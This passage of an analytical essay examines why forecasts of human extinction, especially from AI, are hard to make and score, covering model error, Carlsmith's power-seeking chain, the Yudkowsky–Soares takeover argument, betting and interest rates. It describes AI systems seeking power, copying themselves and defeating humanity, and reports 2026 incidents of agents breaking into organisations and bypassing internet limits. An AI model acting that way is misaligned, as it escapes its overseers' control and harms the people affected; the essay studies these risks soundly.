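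Narayanan and Kapoor's standard would also exclude risks other than AI. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* describes estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuitive and ranging from zero to certainty, but argues that governments must manage the risk with the knowledge they have. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an unexplained probability should persuade nobody, but weak evidence does not show that the risk is small. Nor does it settle who should bear the burden of proof, a question they answer based on their view of liberty.

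### When the calculation itself is wrong

A forecaster who does have a model faces a different problem, which is that the model may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound, and read the upright bar as "given that". The full probability is then:

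P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Imagine a laboratory that plans a new kind of experiment. Its safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reviewer finds the report convincing, but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake. If it does, she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experiment causes a disaster. With these figures, which are the ones Ord and colleagues use:

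P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

Her estimate is one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken, known as model error. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubt would raise the total only to about 10.1%, even if disaster were certain whenever the report was wrong.

The thousandfold increase depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the report is wrong:

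| Chance of disaster if the report is wrong | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. The reviewer has to judge how plausible the disaster would be without the report's argument, so she can't rely on the report's calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point against forecasts about AI, since a model can't be used to calculate the probability that it is wrong. But the point applies to physics too. When a calculated risk is extremely small, the final estimate depends mostly on someone's judgement.

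We have more evidence about how often arguments contain mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a wrong dose can kill. Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to an error of calculation, because one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

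They applied the formula to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. One analysis had put the risk that it would destroy the planet below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had ignored observation selection effects. Ord and colleagues count this as a serious flaw. Thomas's reasoning implies that it was not a flaw, in which case the mistake was in Tegmark and Bostrom's published correction rather than in the original analysis.

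*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. The physicists gave more useful reassurance by offering several separate arguments. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. They also argued that if some did not, cosmic rays would already have made similar ones, which would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For a dangerous error to go unnoticed, both arguments would have to fail.

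Some critics worry that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way it could, and that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the formula to their own paper: if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, or 100 times the report's figure.

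### Two calculations about nuclear bombs

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the design of an atomic bomb, suggested that an explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the whole atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning gas would lose heat faster than fusion could produce it, so the fire would go out. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. When Teller and two colleagues wrote up the full calculation in 1946, they still recommended more work on it. The successful test is only weak evidence that the argument was good, because the test would have had the same result if the argument had been flawed but its conclusion true.

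On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bomb, predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the physics but left out one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

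Two calculations are too few to give an error rate, but Castle Bravo shows that expert physicists could overlook an important reaction even when they knew that lives depended on the answer. A similar oversight in the calculation about the atmosphere might have killed everyone, leaving nobody to discover the mistake.

### Which methods do best?

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed more than 60 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. Their definition of existential risk was broad and included the collapse of civilisation. They rated ten methods on four criteria, and six of the methods show the pattern:

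| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a large existing model | High | High | Very low | High |
| Network of linked probabilities | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Extending past data or a simple model | Low | Low | High | Low |
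| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |

No method was best on every criterion. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Estimates based on data or a model could still disagree. Two groups applied the same simple model to the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

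Beard and colleagues recommend more structured questioning, in which experts have to give reasons and can revise their answers. They describe an unpublished survey in which specialists in infectious disease at first refused to accept that a natural disease could kill a billion people. When the interviewer asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. This kind of questioning can show why experts disagree, but it still leaves them with no past cases to estimate from.

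In his reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), Baum noted that the methods with the best results were generally the hardest to use. He added that an estimate has to cover both the chance of an event, such as a nuclear war, and the chance that it is severe enough to count. He also questioned whether the numbers are always needed, since an action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that there is a trade-off between quality and ease of use, but thought that researchers in the field could easily improve on both.

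### How much any unprecedented event shares

Most of these difficulties would remain if humanity were certain to survive. If the worst that superintelligent AI could do was kill a tenth of humanity, forecasters would still have no good set of past cases to compare it with and no tested theory of whether people would build it or lose control of it. Baum says his points about method apply equally to global catastrophes, which he usually defines as the collapse of modern civilisation. Physicists also had no past nuclear explosions from which to estimate the risks of the first one, and that would have been true even if it had endangered only the test site.

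People can check a model of extinction risk less fully than a model of a local accident. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk estimate against smaller and more common disasters of the same kind, as astronomers do with small asteroids. If the worst possible accident would destroy a town, the smaller disasters may resemble it quite closely. The disasters available for testing an estimate of extinction risk are far less severe than extinction, although they are also far less severe than a survivable catastrophe that killed billions.

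The number of lives at stake also affects how precise an estimate has to be. If an accident could kill 1,000 people, the difference between a risk of one in a million and one in a billion hardly matters, because the expected number of deaths is far below one either way. If it could kill all eight billion people, the expected number falls from 8,000 at the higher risk to 8 at the lower, before counting future generations. Estimates of extinction risk therefore have to distinguish between probabilities so small that model error can exceed them. The same is true to a lesser degree of a survivable catastrophe that could kill a billion people, for which the expected number of deaths falls from 1,000 to one.

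## Steps between a technology and extinction, and human responses along the way

A forecaster who has no past cases to count and no tested model can still divide the route to extinction into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a well-known example for AI. It considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and military strategy. It estimates the chance that such systems would permanently take control from humanity by 2070.

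| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
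| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10%. He called the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

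Small changes in the probability of each step can change the total a lot. The total would be 12.7% if every step were ten percentage points more likely, up to a maximum of 100%, and 1.6% if every step were ten points less likely. The higher total is almost eight times the lower one, yet few people could defend 65% against 55% or 75% for any one step.

Humanity could survive the disaster at the fourth step, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. If the chain ended there, the same ten-point changes would put the probability between 6% and 25%, a factor of four. The last two steps double that factor. A longer chain therefore makes the forecast less certain, but most of the uncertainty exists even without a threat to humanity's future. A forecast of extinction would need one more step, because people might survive losing control. If half of these catastrophes ended in extinction,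 Carlsmith's original figure would fall to about 2.6% for extinction.

### Routes that the list leaves out

A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity even when there was no strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his total as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

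Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, thinks the total is far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra step lowers their total. This is known as the multi-stage fallacy. Someone who gives every step 50% will get 1.6% from six steps and 12.5% from three, whatever the subject. How finely a question is divided can also affect how people judge each part.

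Soares adds that later steps should often be close to certain once the earlier ones have happened. If the first few steps happen, they may share a cause, such as incompetence in companies and governments, which would make the remaining steps likely too. Carlsmith agrees in principle, but replies that some of the uncertainties seem unrelated, since the technical difficulty of making AI safe doesn't depend on how well society responds.

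To show how much the framing matters, Soares also listed what humanity might need to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone might cautiously give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of disaster. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that Carlsmith's breakdown is about avoiding a catastrophe, when it should be about reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely, and that this may bias risk estimates downwards.

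Carlsmith answers that some events require several things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities of the steps. Soares's three conditions for survival are not as strictly required, because humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research community if the problem is easy. Carlsmith thinks his own steps are close to necessary, and doubts that the routes they leave out account for more than half of the total risk. If he is right, including those routes would at most double his 5% estimate.

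Soares put his own numbers on the same six steps (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%) and got about 69%, so missing routes are not the main reason the two men disagree. He also got 77% from a three-step version, which suggests that the number of steps had some effect on his estimate too. But most of the gap between 5% and 69% comes from different views about the technology and human competence, which rearranging the steps won't settle.

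### Predicting the end without the path

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a forecaster can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of the book, quotes two of their examples. Nobody knows which numbers will win a lottery, but your ticket will almost certainly lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt. Soares and Yudkowsky call these predictions "easy calls". Passages quoted in *Book Review* show that they think it is much harder to predict when things will happen and who will do them.

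The logic is sound. The probability of an outcome is a sum over all the paths that might lead to it:

P(outcome) = sum of P(path) × P(outcome | path)

If nearly every path leads to the same outcome, a forecaster can be very wrong about which path is likely and still be right about the outcome.

An amateur who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't predict its moves but can predict that she will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect that people can't predict how a superhuman AI would win a conflict with humanity but can predict that it would win. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so AI systems with very different goals could all have a reason to seek power. A superhuman AI could think much faster than people, copy itself, and invent weapons nobody had thought possible. It would need only one successful plan. If it had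 ten plans, each with an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 89%. Showing that any particular plan is far-fetched would therefore do little to refute the forecast.

Critics reply that the chess example assumes what is in dispute, that the AI would be overwhelmingly more capable and determined to win. Chess has two players with opposite aims and equal starting forces, whereas a real conflict might involve many AI systems, some of them helping people, and an AI might have no motive to fight. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur player, tested how much the starting forces matter by playing against Stockfish when it had no queen. He lost only one game out of ten. When Stockfish gave up just a rook, it won about 20 games in a row. Superior skill can overcome some disadvantages but not others, and nobody knows how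 large a disadvantage a new AI system would start with.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists some obstacles. Companies could make it harder for an AI to steal a copy of itself, laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and other AI systems could watch for signs of malice. A good defence might block several plans at once, so their chances of success are not independent and the 89% figure would be too high. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that people would not know how to keep the other systems on their side. Kraus thinks that may be easier than they expect.

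The evidence also differs. People are sure about lottery tickets, ice cubes and Stockfish because they have seen the results many times. They have never seen a conflict with a superhuman AI, so confidence about its result has to come from a theory of what such a system would want and could do. That theory has to cover much the same questions as Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth steps. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less convinced that it would choose to. Even the book includes examples of easy calls that failed, such as Vesna Vulović, who survived a plane crash in 1972.

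Extinction is easier to predict than a smaller disaster in one way, because it is permanent. If the risk stayed at 1 in 1,000 every year, the chance of extinction within 1,000 years would be 63%, and a forecaster could calculate this without knowing the year or the cause. But the calculation assumes that people never reduce the risk.

### Forecasts that change what people do

Narayanan and Kapoor name technological progress and governance as the unknowns with AI, and both depend partly on what people expect. By contrast, what astronomers publish about an asteroid affects its orbit only if someone decides to deflect it.

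Carlsmith's estimate already allows for human responses. He gave a 35% chance that the fourth step would not happen, partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. Soares expects people to waste such warnings, as he thinks they did with COVID-19, which cost about $10 trillion but did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but noted that the much smaller accidents at the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear plants had also provoked reactions worth learning from. He thinks that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, countries could ban research and even threaten war against those that broke the bans. Soares agrees that such a disaster might change minds, but thinks an AI capable of it could probably kill everyone.

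A self-defeating forecast fails because people hear it and act to prevent what it predicts. The usual example is Y2K. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s experts warned that power, banking and transport might break down. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

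*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) lists Y2K among predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong. Many programmers would say that was because they fixed the computers. The faults were certainly real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer with a date error miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But countries such as Italy and South Korea spent much less on repairs than the United States and also had few serious problems. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries depended less on old computers and benefited from software that others had already corrected. The argument is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2000 without the repairs. The repairs probably prevented many failures, but it is much less clear whether they prevented a catastrophe.

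A good model can partly show what would have happened if people had not responded to a threat. In the 1980s scientists warned that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase them out. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) calculated that about two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. This calculation was possible because chemists understand the reactions, though the size of the unregulated industry was still a guess.

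A forecaster can try to account for how she expects people to react. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and the chance they act is twice the probability she announces.

| Probability she announces | Chance that people act | Resulting probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 12% |
| 12% | 24% | 32% |
| 24% | 47% | 24% |

If a forecaster announces a 40% risk of extinction, people take fright and the risk falls to 12%. If she announces 12%, they relax and it rises to 32%. In this example, only an announcement of about 24% matches the risk that results. Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that such a forecast exists whenever people's reaction has no sudden jumps as the forecast changes. But to find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react, and for extinction she has no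 past reactions to study.

### Forecasts for a stated policy

Another solution is to give a separate forecast for each policy. In the example above, the forecaster could announce "40% if nobody acts and 5% if people do". Both numbers stay correct however people react, so she no longer has to predict politics. Climate scientists similarly project warming under different emission scenarios.

When forecasts are made for several possible policies, only the forecast for the policy that people choose can be checked. A forecast of what will happen if a policy is adopted can also mislead about the policy's effect. Governments might agree to a strict treaty on AI only when the danger already looked severe, so extinction could be more common in worlds with a treaty than in worlds without one, even if the treaty always helped. To guide policy, a forecast has to compare what would happen with and without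 the treaty in the same circumstances.

It is also hard to say what "nobody acts" would mean for AI. Companies train their systems to follow instructions and refuse some requests, which makes the systems both safer and easier to sell. Kraus notes that engineers have to build useful products and obey laws such as the European Union's AI Act. A world without any safety work would hardly have a commercial AI industry, so it is a poor baseline for measuring what safety work achieves. A forecaster can instead compare two specific policies, such as current law with and without compulsory outside testing. But current law will change, possibly because of the forecast.

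Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likewise describes loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. If governments took the book's advice and stopped the research, humanity's survival would not be evidence against this conditional prediction, because nobody would have built a superintelligence.

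### Giving the darker prophecy more weight

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when a technology's effects are vast and uncertain, people should listen more to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. He thought that people may gamble with their own interests but not with humanity's existence. He also thought it would be unjust to mock people for warning of a disaster that never came, since they gave the warning to prevent it.

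Jonas's rule is about what to do and doesn't change the estimated probability of extinction. Someone can think that extinction has a 1% chance and still base their decision on that chance. The rule is harder to apply when both choices could lead to disaster. A ban on advanced AI might prevent one disaster but also prevent people from discovering a vaccine that would have stopped another. The rule also doesn't help people choose between a 10% chance of disaster and a one-in-a-billion chance unless they take probability into account.

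Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher influenced by Jonas, thinks the main obstacle is that people do not believe what they know. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argues that a catastrophe seems impossible until it happens, so evidence alone rarely makes people act. He proposes that they treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and then work to avoid it. This sounds contradictory, because a catastrophe that people avoid was never part of the future. Dupuy answers that people should picture a future frightening and believable enough to make them prevent it, while accepting that they could still fail through bad luck. Like the search for the 24% in the table, his approach aims for a prediction that stays accurate after people react to it. But he offers no way to calculate one, and some people who hear that disaster is fated may give up.

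### What AI developers did in 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026), the company stopped its outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

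In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and his company promised to let outside evaluators work inside it. ANI reported that OpenAI made the same promise (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026). Later that month OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also cancelled a release planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026).

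These events are some evidence for Kraus's complaint that the book underestimates how people will react before superhuman AI arrives. In the book's story, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for an AI's attacks, whereas OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents within about a week. But the pauses were voluntary and mostly short. OpenAI began releasing a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Earlier in the year Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The companies changed their training and release plans, but nobody can tell whether this prevented a disaster. Most of the changes also followed incidents that everyone survived, so they are weak evidence of how people react to a forecast of extinction.

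### Do higher stakes make forecasts less stable?

People have more reason to respond to a threat of extinction than to a smaller one, and a stronger response would make a published forecast less stable. In the earlier example, suppose the forecaster revises her announcement each year to match the risk that resulted from the last one. She begins with 40%, and her announcements move up and down by less each year until they settle near 24%. Now suppose people react twice as strongly, so the chance that they act is four times the announced probability, up to 100%. Her announcement of 40% makes action certain, and the risk falls to 5%. When she announces 5%, the chance of action drops to 20% and the risk rises to 33%. Announcing 33% makes action certain again, so her forecasts keep alternating between 5% and 33%.

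It is uncertain whether people react more strongly to larger threats. Many find extinction hard to believe in, and those who do believe in it may think they can do nothing about it. People also tend to act after a disaster has hurt them. If the disaster is survivable, they can still prevent a second one, and a forecaster can study how they responded to the first. With extinction, any response has to come beforehand, prompted by warnings or smaller accidents. A forecaster therefore has to predict how people will react to a danger they have never experienced, with less evidence than she would have for a survivable disaster.

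## Why forecasts of extinction cannot be scored in the usual way

If a forecaster overcomes all of these difficulties and correctly gives human extinction a high probability, nobody will be left to score her forecast or pay her for it. People can score forecasts of extinction only in worlds where it has not happened, and there the lowest forecast always looks best.

### Why reporting zero gets the best score

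The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It takes the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and drops the minus sign. Under both rules, lower scores are better and zero is perfect. But honest reporting is sure to give the best expected score only if someone will score the forecast whatever happens. The table shows the scores a forecaster can expect if she believes extinction has a 10% chance.

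| Probability she reports | Brier, both outcomes marked | Brier, only survival marked | Logarithmic, both outcomes marked | Logarithmic, only survival marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.0001 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction is 10% likely. If someone will be able to score her forecast whether or not extinction happens, she does best by reporting 10%. If nobody can score it after extinction, she does best by reporting 0%, and that would be true even if she thought extinction was 99% likely. After a survivable disaster, people would still be there to score the forecast, so this problem comes entirely from extinction.

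In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that scoring pushes forecasters toward higher probabilities for rare events. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so a forecaster who is unsure about a rare event has a reason to report the higher end of her range. This holds for rare disasters that people survive, but after extinction nobody would be left to impose the penalty. Forecasters may ignore scores that are decades away and say what they think, but the scoring rule would not be their reason for doing so.

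### No lessons from the event itself

Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that humanity cannot handle such risks by trial and error, because it would have no chance to learn from the error. For the same reason, people cannot learn by trial and error whose forecasts of extinction to trust. In the earlier example, ten independent dangers each have a 5% chance of happening. Suppose Ann gives each of them 5% and Ben gives each 0%. If the dangers are survivable, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them happens and everyone learns that Ben was wrong. If each would cause extinction, there is still a 40% chance that Ben is wrong, but nobody would survive to find out, so anyone able to score the forecasts would give Ben a perfect score.

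Surviving all ten dangers favours Ben's forecast over Ann's by only about 1.7 to 1, and nobody would be left to see a result that favoured Ann's. People can still learn from smaller accidents, as bomb designers learned about lithium-7 from the Castle Bravo test, but they then have to judge how much such an accident reveals about one that would cause extinction.

### What a good record on other questions can show

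A forecaster could instead earn trust on questions that do get answers, such as elections. Narayanan and Kapoor object that you can't tell from an ordinary record whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. They calculate how many forecasts it would take to be 95% confident that the first forecaster will have the better score.

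If the floor is ε (here 1%) and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only a fraction ε of events fall below the floor, and the two forecasters agree on all the rest. On those events, the second forecaster's error is at most ε. The Brier score squares errors, so her expected score on them is worse by an amount of order ε², which becomes ε³ when averaged over all events. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities, and its gap is of order ε on those events and ε² overall.

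Luck easily hides gaps this small, because even a perfect forecaster scores badly when something unlikely happens. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so after N forecasts:

typical error in the average score ≈ √(0.1 / N)

This has to be smaller than the gap between the forecasters. Ignoring constant factors, that gives:

| Rule | Size of the gap | Forecasts needed |
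|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ε² = 1 in 10,000 | 1/ε⁴ = 100 million |
| Brier | ε³ = 1 in a million | 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion |

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Roughly five of those 1,000 events would happen, whereas the second forecaster would have expected ten.

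Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. But no forecaster has answered 1,000 suitable questions about rare events, and testing probabilities near one in a million would require far more. Even then, skill at forecasting rare floods might not carry over to AI. The same problems would arise with a rare accident that killed a thousand people, so they come from the rarity of the event rather than from extinction.

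### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to reward forecasters before the outcome is known, which matters for extinction because nobody could be paid afterwards. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median.

To show why this might produce honest answers, Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and any of these would win. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does serious work, they have to do it too to match her.

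Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021 they answered ten questions about 30 June, on subjects such as oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in New York. One group could win prizes for accuracy. Another could win prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. A control group could win only by lottery. On central estimates, the accuracy and matching groups did about equally well (median scores of −0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and both beat the control group (−0.34). On the full range of estimates, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

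The test shows that people will work to match a good panel. But the superforecasters on this panel had shown their accuracy on short-range questions, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasting extinction.

A second study shows how a panel can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020 two teams of strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams worked separately and ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths that year was 280,000, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes given forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs.

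Narayanan and Kapoor add that reciprocal scoring works only if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and there is no easier way to guess what others will say. They doubt that effort would uncover much evidence about extinction from AI. Forecasters can also now guess each other's answers easily, because the organisers of the XPT, which used reciprocal scoring, have published its median forecasts. The method therefore solves the payment problem that extinction creates, but it can't correct a mistake that most forecasters share.

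### Bets in which the sceptic pays first

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect her winnings if she is right. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012, in which the sceptic pays her in advance and she repays him a larger sum if the world survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world does not count as ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, although he could not collect the money.

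The probability at which this bet breaks even depends on the interest that people can earn elsewhere. If p is the chance that the world ends in this way and r is the yearly interest rate after inflation, the bet is fair when:

100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)¹³

| Interest rate after inflation | Chance of the world ending at which the bet is fair |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

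Caplan regarded the bet mainly as a wager that interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. Other readers wondered whether anyone would remember to settle the bet. Yudkowsky said that it did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two large bets in 2016, and he was jokingly trying to use Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world.

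In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announced that he had paid Greg Colburn $250 on the same terms, with $500 due in 2030. The bet is fair if the chance of the world ending is about 46%, given an interest rate of 2% and less than four years until repayment. If Colburn is betting only for the money, his probability should be higher, but people also make such bets for publicity.

Caplan thinks that people who truly expected AI to kill everyone would borrow as much as they could and enjoy their final years. That makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain that extinction is near. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance over the next four years will probably have to repay her debts, and the risk lowers the effective annual interest rate on her loan by only about 2.6 percentage points.

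### What interest rates might reveal

If many people expected extinction, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to infer what investors expected from AI. Because inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or market prices were badly wrong. People who fear extinction change their saving and borrowing beforehand, so this test, unlike a bet, doesn't require a payment afterward.

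In simplified form, the standard theory is:

interest rate after inflation ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth rate

Here γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, expected growth is 1% and γ is 2, the interest rate is 3%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate to 4%, and so would an increase in expected growth to 1.5%. A high rate is therefore not enough to tell whether investors expect extinction or faster growth.

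In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues used data from inflation-linked bonds and inflation forecasts for 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term interest rates. They keep the argument in a 2026 version, which Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations of rapid growth were not yet visible in interest rates.

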